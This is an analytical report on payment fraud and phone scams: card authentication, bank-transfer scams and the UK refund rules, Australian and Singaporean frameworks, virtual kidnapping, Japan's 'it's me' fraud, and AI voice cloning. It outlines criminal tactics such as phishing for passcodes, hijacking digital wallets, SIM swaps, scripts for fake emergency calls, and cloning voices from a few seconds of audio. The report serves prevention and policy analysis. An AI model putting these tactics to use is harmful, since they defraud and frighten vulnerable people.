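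European law later made such checks a general requirement, known as strong customer authentication. Customers must confirm a payment with at least two of three things: something they know, such as a password; something they have, such as a phone; and a physical trait, such as a fingerprint. For a remote payment, the resulting code must also be specific to the amount and the recipient, so that a criminal cannot use it for a different purchase. Many banks check that a customer has their phone by sending it a one-time passcode, a short number that soon expires.

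Banks use risk scoring to decide which purchases to check this way. Like the phone carriers' profiling software, it looks for departures from a customer's habits, such as an unusual location. European rules let payment firms with low fraud rates skip authentication for remote payments of up to €500 that look safe. A firm that does so is liable if the payment proves unauthorised, which gives it a reason to choose carefully which payments to exempt.

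Britain began enforcing strong authentication for online card purchases in March 2022. Card-not-present losses fell 13% between 2021 and 2023, and cases fell 12%. The new checks probably helped, though losses had already dropped by almost a fifth in the three years before 2021. But between 2023 and 2025, cases rose 50% and losses rose 17%.

### The European evidence

Card fraud losses in the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) grew no faster than spending in 2024, much as in Britain. Losses rose 4% to €1.3 billion but fell slightly relative to spending, to 3.3 cents per €100, according to the *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* by the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank.

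Remote payments made up 28% of card spending but 83% of card fraud by value. Their fraud rate was 9.1 cents per €100, compared with 0.7 cents for payments in person.

Within the European Economic Area (EEA), card payments without strong authentication had twice the fraud rate of payments with it. When the shop's payment firm was outside the EEA, where the law may not require strong authentication, payments without it had three times the fraud rate of payments with it. Card payments to recipients outside the EEA had about 17 times the fraud rate of domestic ones.

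These comparisons don't isolate the effect of authentication. Shops outside the area differ in other ways, and criminals may choose them because they expect weaker checks. Within the area, banks tend to skip authentication when a payment looks safe, so the payments they do authenticate are riskier to begin with. This should make authentication look less effective than it is, and it probably also explains why authenticated bank transfers have a higher fraud rate than exempt ones.

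Risk scoring worked fairly well. Remote card payments that skipped authentication because software rated them low-risk had a fraud rate of about 8 cents per €100 in late 2024, a little below the average for all remote card payments.

### Passcodes and digital wallets

A passcode shows that someone has received a message on the customer's phone, but not that the customer is typing it in. Criminals who already have a card's details now pose as a bank or another trusted organisation and persuade the customer to reveal the code. UK Finance says they use it either for a single online purchase or to register the card in a digital wallet, an app for paying by phone instead of with the card.

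Registering a victim's card in a phone wallet is more valuable to a criminal because the bank checks the customer's identity only once, when the card is added. The bank then gives that phone its own payment credential, and later purchases need only the phone's usual unlocking method, which the criminal controls. FICO warns that the criminal can then spend large amounts unchecked. Tying passcodes to an amount and a recipient does not help, because adding a card to a wallet is not a payment.

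But banks and a few wallet companies control registration, so they can add safeguards there. Banks can state plainly in the message that the code will add the card to a new phone, ask for approval in their own app instead of sending a code, or limit spending from a newly registered wallet.

Some criminals obtain codes without talking to the customer. In a SIM swap, they get a phone company to move the victim's number to a SIM card they control, so they receive the bank's messages. Cifas, a British fraud-prevention body, recorded 4,109 unauthorised SIM swaps in the first half of 2026, up 402% in a year, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Fraud Cases Hit Record High in 2026*.

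British losses from card accounts opened with stolen or fake documents halved between 2023 and 2025, from £31.8 million to £16.1 million, even though AI should make documents easier to forge.

UK Finance reports that British banks fully refund customers in more than 98% of unauthorised fraud cases. The banks therefore have a strong reason to fix weak passcodes. Banks' incentives vary more elsewhere in Europe. Payment users in the EEA bore 38% of card fraud losses in 2024, and their share ranged from 12% to more than 87% by country.

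The British government is reviewing its defences against unauthorised fraud. In July 2026 it called for evidence on digital wallets, AI and weaknesses in authentication, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Government publishes call for evidence in relation to unauthorised fraud* (2026). The government also plans, according to FIN's *Home Office calls for evidence on unauthorised fraud*, to remove the strong authentication rules from the Payment Services Regulations, though the effect will depend on what replaces them.

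The long rise in British cases has paused. Unauthorised fraud cases, about 99% of which involve cards, fell 17% to 1.64 million in the first half of 2026, according to Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026). Losses fell only 2%, to £343.5 million, so the average loss per case rose about 18%. Losses from authorised push payment fraud, in which criminals trick customers into sending the money themselves, rose 22% over the same period.

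## Bank-transfer scams in Britain, Australia and Singapore

A bank's identity checks cannot stop authorised push payment (APP) fraud, because the real customer passes them and sends the money. Most British victims pay through Faster Payments, which moves money between banks almost at once, so the criminal can often move it on before the victim has doubts.

British losses to authorised push payment (APP) fraud reached £316 million in the first half of 2026, nearly as much as losses to unauthorised fraud, although there were far fewer APP cases. Business Quarter's figures imply an average loss of about £2,280 per APP case, eleven times the average for unauthorised fraud.

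### Redirected payments and trusted payees

In some APP frauds, the victim means to pay a legitimate person or business but sends the money to a criminal's account. A home buyer, for example, may get an email with new bank details that appears to be from their solicitor. In others, the person the victim means to pay is the criminal, such as someone selling a car they don't have or the manager of a fake fund.

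Britain's largest banks began introducing a name check called Confirmation of Payee in 2020. The customer enters the payee's name and account details, and their bank asks the receiving bank whether the name matches the account. If it doesn't, the customer sees a warning and decides whether to go ahead. The home buyer would probably see a warning, because the solicitor's name would not match the criminal's account, but the car buyer would not, because the account belongs to the person they intend to pay.

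The table groups UK Finance's eight types of APP fraud by whether the criminal redirected the payment or was the intended payee.

| Year | Redirected payments | Trusted payees | All APP fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | £220.3m | £200.5m | £420.7m |
| 2021 | £284.2m | £298.8m | £583.2m |
| 2022 | £240.5m | £244.6m | £485.2m |
| 2023 | £198.1m | £261.5m | £459.7m |
| 2024 | £160.1m | £323.9m | £484.0m |
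| 2025 | £139.3m | £437.2m | £576.4m |

Between 2021 and 2025, losses from redirected payments fell by £145 million and losses to trusted payees rose by £138 million, so the total hardly changed. This could reflect almost complete displacement, but it is impossible to tell from the amounts lost whether the same criminals switched. Losses from purchase scams, in which the goods never arrive, have grown every year since 2020, including 2021, when losses from redirected payments were also growing.

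| Type of fraud | 2020 | 2021 | 2025 | Share of 2025 losses returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police or bank impersonation | £90.9m | £137.3m | £55.5m | 80% |
| Other impersonation | £55.8m | £77.5m | £36.9m | 80% |
| Invoice fraud | £68.8m | £56.7m | £41.3m | 48% |
| Chief-executive fraud | £4.8m | £12.7m | £5.6m | 20% |
| Investment | £109.4m | £171.7m | £221.5m | 48% |
| Purchase | £51.1m | £64.1m | £118.1m | 78% |
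| Advance fee | £22.2m | £32.1m | £58.4m | 60% |
| Romance | £17.8m | £30.9m | £39.2m | 67% |

In 2025, losses from invoice fraud and both kinds of impersonation were the lowest in the series, which began in 2020. Chief-executive fraud, in which the criminal poses as the victim's boss, was at its lowest since 2020. But losses from all four trusted-payee scams were the highest on record.

Name checks cannot be the whole reason for the fall in redirected payments. Losses to scammers impersonating police and banks rose by half in 2021, after the largest banks had begun introducing the checks. A caller who has convinced a victim that their savings are in danger can also invent a reason for the mismatched name. UK Finance thinks advertising campaigns and payment warnings taught people how real banks behave, but it has not published a test of this.

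### Warnings and holds

Banks also try to interrupt suspicious payments. They used to concentrate on large payments, but many now tailor their warnings to the customer and the likely type of scam. In the riskiest cases a specialist may phone the customer to talk them out of paying, which some banks call "breaking the spell". Since October 2024 the law has given banks up to 72 extra hours to investigate a payment they have good reason to suspect.

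Branch staff can call the police under a scheme called the Banking Protocol. In April 2025 two customers who had paid a roofing company £16,000 came to their branch because the roofers wanted another £15,000. Police arrested the roofers, who had followed the customers there and were waiting outside in a van. UK Finance credits the scheme with preventing £58.8 million of losses in 2025. But only 6% of authorised push payment (APP) losses that year went through branches, compared with 52% through mobile banking.

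Romance scams are especially hard to interrupt. Victims make an average of 9.7 payments, and the early ones are usually small and don't look unusual. By the time the amounts grow, the victim has a history of paying the recipient.

### Mandatory refunds

Until 2024 most large British banks followed a voluntary refund code. In 2023 its members refunded 68% of the money their customers lost to APP fraud, while other firms refunded 17%. On 7 October 2024 the Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) made refunds compulsory for Faster Payments, and the Bank of England did the same for CHAPS, a system for large payments.

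The rules protect individuals, very small businesses and charities. The victim's bank must normally pay within five business days, up to £85,000 per claim, and may deduct up to £100. It can refuse to pay a customer who was too careless, for example by ignoring a specific warning, but not if the customer was vulnerable in a way that made the scam harder to resist. Customers have 13 months from the payment to claim.

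The bank that received the money must pay half the refund, and the victim's bank pays the other half. Previously, a bank that let a criminal open an account rarely bore any of the loss. As with counterfeit cards, the rule moved the cost to a firm that could have prevented the fraud.

The rules generally don't cover payments abroad, payments to cryptocurrency exchanges or transfers between a customer's own accounts, so refund rates depend heavily on which losses they include. PSR (2026) reports that victims got back 88% of the money in eligible claims during the first 18 months, but about three in ten claims were not eligible. In UK Finance's figures, which include payments abroad and losses by larger businesses, victims got back 61% of all APP losses in 2025.

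In the PSR's *APP Fraud Survey 2025* (2025), conducted online, 39% of the 506 recent victims said they had received no refund. About half of these had not asked for one, most often because they thought a refund was impossible. Most of the victims had lost less than £200, so the £100 deduction could also take much of a refund.

### Did the refund rule reduce fraud?

The consumer group Which? urged the Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) not to give in to industry pressure for weaker refund rules. One argument for strict rules is that a bank has more reason to prevent fraud if it has to refund the victims. The best evidence on this comes from Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the PSR commissioned. The evaluation uses data from 23 payment firms, a survey of some of those firms, and interviews with industry and consumer groups.

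In the first year of mandatory refunds, monthly scam losses over Faster Payments were about 21% lower than in April to December 2023, after adjusting for a regular summer peak. That is equivalent to £73 million a year. Losses also fell from £181 to £116 for every £1 million sent.

Firms with the worst records improved most. The five that had received the most fraud relative to their total payments cut that rate by 52% to 94%. Among the five that had received the least, the largest cut was 23%, and some made no progress. One firm outside the old voluntary code said the prospect of paying refunds had prompted a review led by its chief executive, followed by new detection software and payment holds. Its losses were about half what it had forecast.

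This pattern is consistent with the rule having worked but does not prove it. Firms with unusually high fraud rates in 2023 might have improved anyway, and those outside the code often had weaker controls to begin with. The rule covered every firm at once, so there was no comparison group. The true effect could also be larger than 21%, since fraud might have grown without the rule. BioCatch, which sells fraud detection, recorded a 62% rise in attempted scams at nine British financial institutions in 2025.

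UK Finance's figures show APP losses rising 19% in 2025, which seems to contradict the evaluation. Most of the disagreement arises because the two sources date losses differently. If someone paid into a fake fund in June 2023, discovered the fraud in December 2024 and got the bank's decision in January 2025, Frontier Economics would count the loss in 2023 and UK Finance would count it in 2025. A claims company's data, cited in the evaluation, suggest that investment-scam victims may take 18 months on average to report.

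Frontier Economics compared only scams reported within six months, so that recent months would not look better just because some victims had not yet come forward. The comparison is therefore fair for purchase scams, but it cannot show what happened to investment scams, the largest category by value.

However, late reporting doesn't fully explain UK Finance's numbers. Excluding investment scams, its APP losses rose slightly, from £351.9 million in 2023 to £354.9 million in 2025. Those totals include payments abroad and by larger businesses, so losses on the payments the rule covers may still have fallen, but the totals don't show that APP fraud as a whole shrank.

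The figures for 2026 are worse. The 22% rise in APP losses in the first half came with a 25% rise in cases. Purchase scams made up about 69% of cases, and buyers usually notice fairly soon that their goods have not arrived. Advance fee cases more than doubled. Some investment losses may still date from before October 2024, but the growth in cases suggests any early improvement has weakened.

Early reports of a fall call for particular caution. UK Finance's first figures for 2024, reported in Which?'s *Fraud losses hit £1.17bn for second year running*, put APP losses at just over £450 million and showed 20% fewer cases than in 2023. UK Finance has since revised the losses to £484.0 million, and its current series shows almost no change in cases.

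The PSR's first claim count also made the new rules look better than they were. Payment Expert (2025) reported about 46,000 claims in the first three months, compared with an average of 56,000 in similar periods of 2023. The PSR warned that definitions had changed. Its count excludes payments made before the rules began, so it was bound to start low and grow as victims came forward.

### Payments outside the refund rules

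Criminals can avoid British refund rules by having victims send money abroad. Frontier Economics estimates that individuals' losses on such payments rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025, after several stable years. Losses on payments to cryptocurrency exchanges rose from about £59 million to £153 million, but that increase began in 2023, well before refunds became compulsory.

Which? has also drawn attention to transfers between accounts at the same bank, which the mandatory scheme does not cover. UK Finance counted 17,959 such fraudulent payments in 2025, up from 1,646 in 2023, though they totalled only £9.2 million.

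If the refund rule caused the whole £39 million increase in payments abroad, displacement cancelled more than half of the measured £73 million gain. Most people interviewed for the evaluation believed criminals had moved at least some of their activity, but nobody could say how much.

Whether the policy was worth its cost also depends on displacement. Payment firms spent an extra £44 million to £56 million a year on fraud prevention, claims and administration. Their total refunds did not change, because they refunded a larger share of a smaller loss. The measured fall in fraud therefore exceeded the extra costs by £17 million to £29 million a year. Adding an assumed £18 million for scams that victims had not yet reported, and subtracting £39 million for payments abroad, changes this to between a £4 million loss and an £8 million gain.

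Frontier Economics still judges the net benefit positive because it expects fraud would otherwise have grown. The calculation leaves out the distress that people avoided when scams were prevented, and the inconvenience of delays to legitimate payments.

### Are customers less careful?

There is little sign so far that mandatory refunds have led customers to take more risks with their money or invent scams to claim it back, as critics feared. Banks rejected 3% of claims in the first 18 months because the customer had not taken enough care, and the share fell to 2% in early 2026. They rejected only 0.5% of claims by value as false.

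These are weak measures of behaviour. Banks told the evaluators that carelessness was hard to establish even when they suspected it. One firm refused more than a quarter of its claims for carelessness, while others never did. Some firms also suspected more false claims than they could prove.

A better reason to doubt that the rule has made people careless is that few know about it. In the August 2025 survey, 23% of adults had heard of it, and only 4% were sure they had. Only 27% felt confident that they would get their money back if they paid a fraudster. People may become less careful as more of them learn about the rule.

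Customers may also be more willing to accept protective checks than banks assume. In the same survey, 83% of adults said they would accept slight delays to keep their payments safe. But it is easier to agree to a hypothetical delay than to wait through a real one, and Frontier Economics did not put a value on the delays that stronger checks have caused.

### Platforms and phone companies

British banks argue that they are paying for fraud that begins elsewhere. According to UK Finance, 66% of authorised push payment (APP) fraud cases in 2025 started online and 17% by phone or text. It also says that online platforms profit from the fraud they carry. The online cases were mostly small purchase scams, so they made up only 32% of losses, while calls and texts made up 28%. In the first half of 2026, each channel accounted for 33% of losses.

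These shares are based on what victims told their banks, and UK Finance does not check individual cases. The share of losses with no known origin grew from 4% in 2022 to 24% in 2025, which makes it hard to tell whether platforms' role in fraud is growing or shrinking.

The argument about incentives is still sound. A platform that sells a fraudulent advert earns money from it and does not have to refund the victim. Platforms could also catch more of these adverts. When UK Finance shared intelligence with one large platform in a trial, detection of fraudulent adverts improved by 30%. The industry wants marketplaces to verify sellers and offer secure payment, and technology and phone companies to help pay for prevention. It also wants the communications regulator, Ofcom, to impose stricter duties on platforms.

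But banks also control the accounts that criminals need to receive the money. Before the refund rule, the rate of incoming fraud, relative to total payments, was 25 to 40 times as high at the worst firms as at the best. Differences in their customers may explain some of that gap, but the worst firms later improved, which suggests they could have done more earlier. Making platforms pay as well as banks would give both a reason to act against fraud.

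### Australia's shared duties

Australia has tried to bring banks, phone companies and platforms into one system. The National Anti-Scam Centre, which the country's competition regulator opened in July 2023, collects scam reports and passes information between companies and the authorities. It also forms temporary teams, called fusion cells, that each work on one problem. The first focused on investment scams.

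In February 2025 Australia's Parliament passed the Scams Prevention Framework. It requires companies in chosen industries to prevent, detect, report, disrupt and respond to scams, with fines that can exceed A$50 million. The government planned to start with banks, phone companies and certain online platforms, including social media.

Australian victims do not get an automatic refund, but they can seek compensation from a company that failed in its duties, first by complaining to it and then through an independent dispute service. British victims do not have to show that their bank did anything wrong. The Australian approach can make a platform pay for its own failure, but a victim may get nothing if every company followed the rules.

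The table shows reported losses to scams of all kinds. The Australian figures combine several reporting services, and the Singaporean ones come from police reports, so only the changes within each country are comparable.

| Year | Australia | Singapore |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | A$3.1 billion | S$661 million |
| 2023 | A$2.7 billion | S$652 million |
| 2024 | A$2.0 billion | S$1.1 billion |

Australian losses fell by about a third in two years, but they did so before the new duties existed, so the fall cannot be evidence for the framework. The centre and voluntary steps by banks may have contributed. The fall also faltered in the first four months of 2025, when losses reported to Scamwatch, the centre's reporting service, were more than a quarter higher than a year earlier.

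### Singapore's power over victims' accounts

Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework, in force since December 2024, sets out who pays when a victim enters login details on a fake website and a criminal uses them to steal from the account. The bank pays if it failed in its duties, such as sending immediate alerts about payments. If the bank met its duties but the phone company failed to block a scam text as required, the phone company pays. If both met their duties, the victim bears the loss.

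The framework does not cover victims who make the payment themselves, although they accounted for more than four in five scam cases reported in 2024. For these cases, Singapore has since July 2025 allowed police to order banks to restrict a person's account if police reasonably believe the person is about to send money to a scammer. An order lasts up to 30 days, and police can extend it. They are supposed to issue an order only after persuasion has failed, and the person can still ask for money for living expenses.

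This power addresses the weakness of name checks and warnings, which leave the decision to someone who trusts the criminal. It also restricts how adults use their own money before any loss has occurred, and police may mistake a legitimate payment for a scam.

Singapore's losses rose by about 70% in 2024. One cryptocurrency theft accounted for roughly S$125 million of that year's total, but losses would have risen by about half even without it. In the first half of 2025, losses fell 13% year on year to S$456 million. The police power took effect only on 1 July, so it cannot have caused that fall.

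## Fake emergencies and virtual kidnapping before voice cloning

In a distress scam, the caller poses as a relative in urgent trouble, or claims to speak for one, and the victim feels there is no time to think. Criminals ran these scams with ordinary human voices for years before software could cheaply copy a particular person's voice. Virtual kidnapping was common in Mexico, Brazil, Taiwan and the Philippines before it spread through the United States, according to ATTN:'s *What to Do If You Get a Call*. In Japan, callers have posed as sons or grandsons in a related fraud since 2003.

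### From chosen families to whole cities

American police had known about virtual kidnapping for about two decades before it became widespread, according to *FBI warns Californians to not fall for a female caller that screams* (Jakobs, 2017). The early callers spoke Spanish, and some chose targets such as doctors in advance. One ring took almost $190,000 from 124 Latino families, an average of about $1,500 each, in some cases by claiming to hold a relative. The families sent the money through MoneyGram or Western Union to accomplices in California, who passed it on to Mexico (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of California, *Four Members Of Virtual Kidnapping Ring Sentenced*).

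In 2015 virtual kidnapping calls started coming in English. FBI agent Erik Arbuthnot, who led the investigation, found that many came from prisoners in Mexico City with smuggled phones. Some had grown up in the United States and spoke English, so they no longer had to find Spanish-speaking households. They looked up the area code and prefix of a wealthy district, such as Beverly Hills, and dialled the numbers in order.

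In *We Have Your Daughter* (Kushner, 2022), Arbuthnot said that about 100 calls failed for every one that succeeded. In AARP's *FBI Officials Discuss Virtual Kidnappings*, he said that criminals outside prison did not bother with the scheme because it took too long, but that a prisoner could make about $10,000 a month. Prisoners have time to make many calls, and the threat of another sentence means little to someone already serving a long one.

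These figures are an investigator's impressions, and they are not very consistent. Ransoms were usually $2,000 or less, so with one success in 100 calls, a prisoner could make $10,000 from about 500 calls. Someone dialling 12 hours a day, as Arbuthnot describes, could place that many calls in a few days. Either the success rate was lower or the caller kept only part of the money.

### Why a stranger's scream was enough

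The person who answered heard a girl or young woman crying for help. This was usually a recording made by a girlfriend, friend or relative of the prisoners, who played the same one on every call. Many parents responded with a name, asking something like "Mary, are you okay?" A man then came on the line, said he had Mary, and threatened to hurt her unless the parent paid at once. The parent had supplied the name that made the story believable, and in a panic might also give a surname or an address.

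Some people were frightened even though they did not recognise the voice. In 2015, O.C. Smith, a Los Angeles police sergeant, was driving when he heard a woman scream "Daddy, help me". Her voice was unfamiliar, but he felt he could not take the risk. According to *Authorities warn virtual kidnapping scams are on the rise* (Jablon, 2017), Smith bargained the ransom down from $1 million to $350. He paid nothing because he flagged down officers, who confirmed that his children were safe.

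Other people were certain they had heard their own child. Valerie Sobel, who wired $4,000 in 2015, believed the callers had taken her daughter's voice from a voicemail greeting and altered it. Investigators found that the recordings were generic. A victim's certainty about a voice is therefore weak evidence that anyone cloned it.

The callers also had to stop the parent from checking the story. They kept victims on the line, forbade them to take other calls and directed them street by street to a bank or wire office. KQED's *As Mexico Phone Kidnapping Scam Grows, FBI Launches 'Operation Hang Up'* describes a Los Angeles mother whose ordeal lasted nearly eight hours. During the call, her daughter texted to ask whether she had paid "it". The daughter meant a college bill, but the mother thought she meant the ransom.

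Most calls failed because the child was at home or at school, or because the family had no daughter. Some callers got around this by separating the victims from each other. One rang a couple in their Tijuana hotel room, sent the husband out to buy a new phone and throw away his own, and moved the wife to another hotel. Each then believed that a drug cartel was holding the other, and their relatives wired thousands of dollars. A cloned voice might persuade parents who would have noticed that a voice was not their child's, but the caller would still have to keep them from reaching the child.

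### Operation Hotel Tango

The FBI called its investigation Operation Hotel Tango, after the initials of "hostage taking". The FBI identified more than 80 victims in California, Minnesota, Idaho and Texas, with total losses of just over $87,000. Jablon reports that not all of them paid, so the average of about $1,100 per victim understates the average loss among those who did.

Los Angeles police counted at least 250 calls to residents over about two years and losses of roughly $114,000, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FBI, LAPD offer warning about kidnapping scam that targeted hundreds*. That is more than the FBI's total for four states, so the FBI's figure cannot cover all the cases. The two counts probably overlap, so adding them would count some cases twice. Real kidnappings for ransom were much rarer, at 10 to 15 a year in the city.

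These amounts are small. The Los Angeles total is less than the average loss per complaint of business email compromise in 2025. But the counts leave out most of the harm. Many police forces would not take a report from someone who had not paid, and some victims stayed frightened long afterwards. One couple paid, still could not reach their son, who was at a pool party, and searched the bins in a park for his body.

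Limits on wire transfers to Mexico kept most ransoms low. When a family near Houston said it could pay $25,000 in cash, the callers had to collect the money in person. They told the family to leave it in a bin at a school, where a security camera recorded Yanette Rodriguez Acosta picking it up. Prosecutors indicted her in July 2017, and she later received an 88-month sentence. Officials called her case the first federal prosecution for virtual kidnapping, although members of the Spanish-speaking ring had pleaded guilty to federal charges in San Diego three years earlier. Prosecutors also charged Ismael Brito Ramirez, accusing him of running the scheme, but he was already in prison for other crimes.

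The FBI did not expect arrests to end the calls. It started a campaign called Operation Hang Up, which told people to put the phone down and alert the FBI. The FBI (2025) advises people to agree on a family code word, to try to reach their relative before considering payment, and to save any "proof of life" photos, which scammers can now fake. Such advice works only if people remember it while terrified. Smith said that even police training "goes out the window" when the threat is personal.

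### Extortion calls from Mexican prisons

The problem is much larger in Mexico. In 2023 the newspaper Reforma reported that prisoners were making 10,000 extortion calls a day, according to Mexico News Daily's *Security Minister* (2025). Some callers demand protection money from businesses, but an academic quoted in *Security Minister* says false kidnapping is the most common kind of call.

The government began a national campaign against extortion in July 2025. By early November its hotline had taken 83,800 calls, of which 8,682 (about 10%) concerned successful extortion. Of the phone lines people had recently reported, 56% were in 12 prisons.

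That concentration makes the prisons a possible place to stop the calls, but blocking them is difficult. Kushner reports that equipment installed at a prison in the state of Tamaulipas cut off mobile service across the city. By November 2025 the authorities had blocked a third of nearly 2,400 reported numbers, partly by moving or removing antennas. They planned to block signals in early 2026 at 14 federal prisons and all 13 prisons in Mexico City. Blocking signals should work better than blocking individual numbers, because a prisoner can replace a SIM card but cannot easily move to a place with a signal. But callers in other countries can still use the method, which has already spread to prisons in Puerto Rico and the Dominican Republic.

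Reported extortion fell 14% between July and October 2025, but this is weak evidence that fewer crimes occurred. The head of Mexico's National Citizens' Observatory estimates that more than 99% of extortion goes unreported, so a slight drop in victims' willingness to report it could account for the whole fall. INEGI's national victim survey, the *Encuesta Nacional de Victimización y Percepción sobre Seguridad Pública (ENVIPE)* (2025), found that extortion was one of the three most common crimes of 2024. It also found that for 93.2% of crimes of all kinds, either nobody filed a report or the authorities opened no investigation.

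### Japan's "it's me" calls

In the American grandparent scam, the caller poses as a grandchild who needs bail money or has had an accident. The FBI's figures do not separate it from romance fraud, but Japan has better figures for its own version, named after the caller's opening words, *ore ore* ("it's me, it's me"). The victim supplies the relative's name, as in a virtual kidnapping, and the caller then explains why he needs money immediately. Common stories in the 2010s involved debts, a girlfriend's abortion and money embezzled from an employer.

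These calls became noticeable in the summer of 2003, according to the Ministry of Justice's *詐欺事犯者の実態と処遇* (2021), part of its annual report on crime. Police statistics begin in 2004 and cover a wider category, now called special fraud, which also includes false bills, loans and refunds. "It's me" fraud has been the largest type in most years. The wider category has also included sales of fake investments since 2010 and thefts of bank cards by callers' accomplices since 2018, so later totals are not strictly comparable with earlier ones.

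| Year | Recorded cases | Losses | Losses per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 25,667 | ¥28.4 billion | ¥1.1 million |
| 2008 | 20,481 | ¥27.6 billion | ¥1.3 million |
| 2009 | 7,340 | ¥9.6 billion | ¥1.3 million |
| 2010 | 6,888 | ¥11.3 billion | ¥1.6 million |
| 2014 | 13,392 | ¥56.6 billion | ¥4.2 million |
| 2017 | 18,212 | ¥39.5 billion | ¥2.2 million |
| 2021 | 14,461 | ¥27.8 billion | ¥1.9 million |
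| 2024 | 21,043 | ¥71.9 billion | ¥3.4 million |
| 2025 | 27,832 | ¥142.3 billion | ¥5.1 million |

The figures up to 2014 come from the National Police Agency's report for 2015, *平成27年の特殊詐欺認知・検挙状況等について*. Those for 2017 and 2021 come from *オレオレ詐欺をはじめとする特殊詐欺の被害防止対策等について* by Nakamura (中村, 2022), a police official. The last two rows come from Nippon.com's *Fake Police Scams Double in Japan as Financial Losses from Fraud Soar*. The case counts include failed attempts, so the average loss per completed fraud was somewhat higher.

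### The fall of 2009

Cases and losses both fell by almost two-thirds in 2009, a decline that seems to have begun late in 2008. Losses averaged about ¥2.5 billion a month from January to October 2008, according to *振り込め詐欺対策の強化*, published by the Prime Minister's Office of Japan. The full-year total implies an average of only about ¥1.2 billion a month for November and December.

The callers needed phones and bank accounts that police could not trace to them, and the government had been restricting both. From December 2004, buying someone else's bank account was a crime. From April 2006, mobile companies had to check the identity of every new customer, including buyers of prepaid phones. The callers switched from prepaid to rented phones, and from December 2008 rental firms had to check identities too. Police also shared the names of people whose accounts banks had frozen, so that those people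 could not open new ones.

In October 2008 police ran a nationwide campaign of arrests and prevention. That December, more than half of victims were still paying at cash machines, where no clerk could question them, according to the Cabinet Office's *振り込め詐欺（恐喝）防止のためＡＴＭ周辺において注意喚起を行う事業*. The document sets out a plan to pay people to stand near the machines and speak to customers who seemed in trouble.

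The losses were already falling before the rule on rented phones took effect, so the October campaign fits the timing better. Checks by bank staff directly explain little of the fall. Staff at banks and other businesses stopped 12.4% of known payments in 2008 and 14.7% in 2009, while the number of completed frauds fell by 64%. Far fewer victims tried to pay. Arrests, a shortage of usable phones and accounts, and greater public awareness could all have contributed, but the figures do not separate their effects.

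### Couriers

From about 2009, the gangs increasingly sent couriers to victims' homes to collect the money, a change the Ministry of Justice attributes partly to the measures against bank transfers. In April 2010, Kyoto City's *地域安全ニュース* (2010) warned residents about a caller who claimed to belong to the police unit fighting this kind of fraud. He said criminals were misusing the victim's account and that a bank official would come to the house. The visitor then took the victim's bank card and asked for the PIN.

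By 2015 bank transfers accounted for only 19% of losses.

| How the victim paid, 2015 | Completed frauds | Losses | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank transfer | 4,958 | ¥9.3 billion | ¥1.9 million |
| Cash handed over | 4,769 | ¥22.6 billion | ¥4.7 million |
| Cash sent by post or delivery firm | 2,621 | ¥14.7 billion | ¥5.6 million |
| Bank card handed over | 420 | ¥1.1 billion | ¥2.7 million |

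Victims who paid in cash lost, on average, more than twice as much as those who paid by transfer. This helps explain why total losses were twice as high in 2014 as in 2008, even though there were about a third fewer cases. Adding fake investments to the category in 2010 probably explains part of the increase too.

Police can still catch the couriers. In what Japanese police call a "pretending to be fooled" operation, a person who recognises the scam plays along while officers wait for the courier. Police arrested 1,005 people this way in 2015. But most of the people they arrest for these scams are easy to replace. Of the 2,338 people arrested for special fraud in 2025, 1,379 were couriers and only 69 were ringleaders.

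### Checks at the counter

Checks by staff became much more effective after 2009. By 2015, staff at banks, delivery firms and convenience stores were stopping 49.1% of known payments. That year they prevented 12,336 frauds and saved ¥26.6 billion, while victims lost ¥47.7 billion. A bank clerk might ask an elderly customer why they needed so much cash, then call the police if the answer sounded like a scam. Clerks knew to ask older customers because more than nine in ten "it's me" victims were 65 or over.

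In opportunity theory, the clerk is a guardian who, unlike the victim, is not frightened. Police posters, plays and recordings of real calls depended on the victim remembering them at the right moment. Recorded cases rose every year from 2011 to 2017 despite these warnings, though they might have risen faster without them. The count of stopped payments is much more direct evidence that clerks prevented losses, although a few of those customers may have paid the gang later or might have changed their minds without the clerk.

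Banks also gradually lowered the amount that customers could move through a cash machine in a day, with 18 institutions cutting their limits in 2015. Some banks later reduced the transfer limit to zero or almost zero for older customers who had not used a machine to send money in years. Losses fell every year from 2015 to 2021, to about half their 2014 level.

### False police officers

Losses then rose fivefold in four years, to ¥142.3 billion (nearly $1 billion) in 2025. Callers posing as police officers took ¥100.5 billion of that in 11,014 cases, more than twice as many cases as in 2024. They typically told people that criminals had used their bank account or taken out a phone contract in their name. The Japan Times (2025) reports that callers backed up the story with false phone numbers, social media messages and video calls.

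The victims were also younger. The largest group was people in their thirties, although people in their seventies lost the most money. Counter staff who look out for anxious pensioners are less likely to notice a 35-year-old, who may not visit a branch at all.

The callers adapted to the phone rules as well. From about 2016 they used forged documents to get phones from companies that took applications online. More recently they have used call-forwarding services that make a mobile call display a landline number. Some have also moved abroad, out of the direct reach of Japanese police. Of the 60 call bases that police raided in 2015, 47 were in Tokyo, and almost all were rented flats or offices. In August 2025 police in Nagoya displayed phones seized from a base in Cambodia.

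Voice cloning probably explains little of the recent rise, because the victim has never met the supposed police officer, so the caller has no familiar voice to imitate.

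## Voice cloning in family-emergency and kidnapping calls

Voice cloning uses an AI model to produce speech in a particular person's voice from a recording of them. A caller who claims to have kidnapped someone's daughter could use it to imitate her, but how often callers do this is much less clear than news coverage implies.

### What the software does

Early speech software cut recordings of one speaker into fragments and joined them into new sentences, so imitating someone else required a whole new set of recordings. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (Sun, Yang and Lyu, 2026) describes how cloning models avoid this. The model has already learned to produce speech in general, so it needs only a short recording of the new speaker. One part of the model turns that recording into a numerical description of the speaker's voice, and another part speaks whatever text the user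 supplies in a matching voice. A related method, voice conversion, makes one person's speech sound like someone else's.

The recording used to clone a voice can be very short. In tests described in *Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models with a Single Zero-Initialised Layer* (2026), the clone's likeness to the original voice, as scored by software, improved as the recording lengthened to about four seconds and dropped sharply when it was shorter than two. Many people have posted more speech than that on social media. Researchers who want a very good clone still use far more. In *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?*, Gohsen, Libera and colleagues (2026) collected at least an hour of speech from each of the four newsreaders they imitated.

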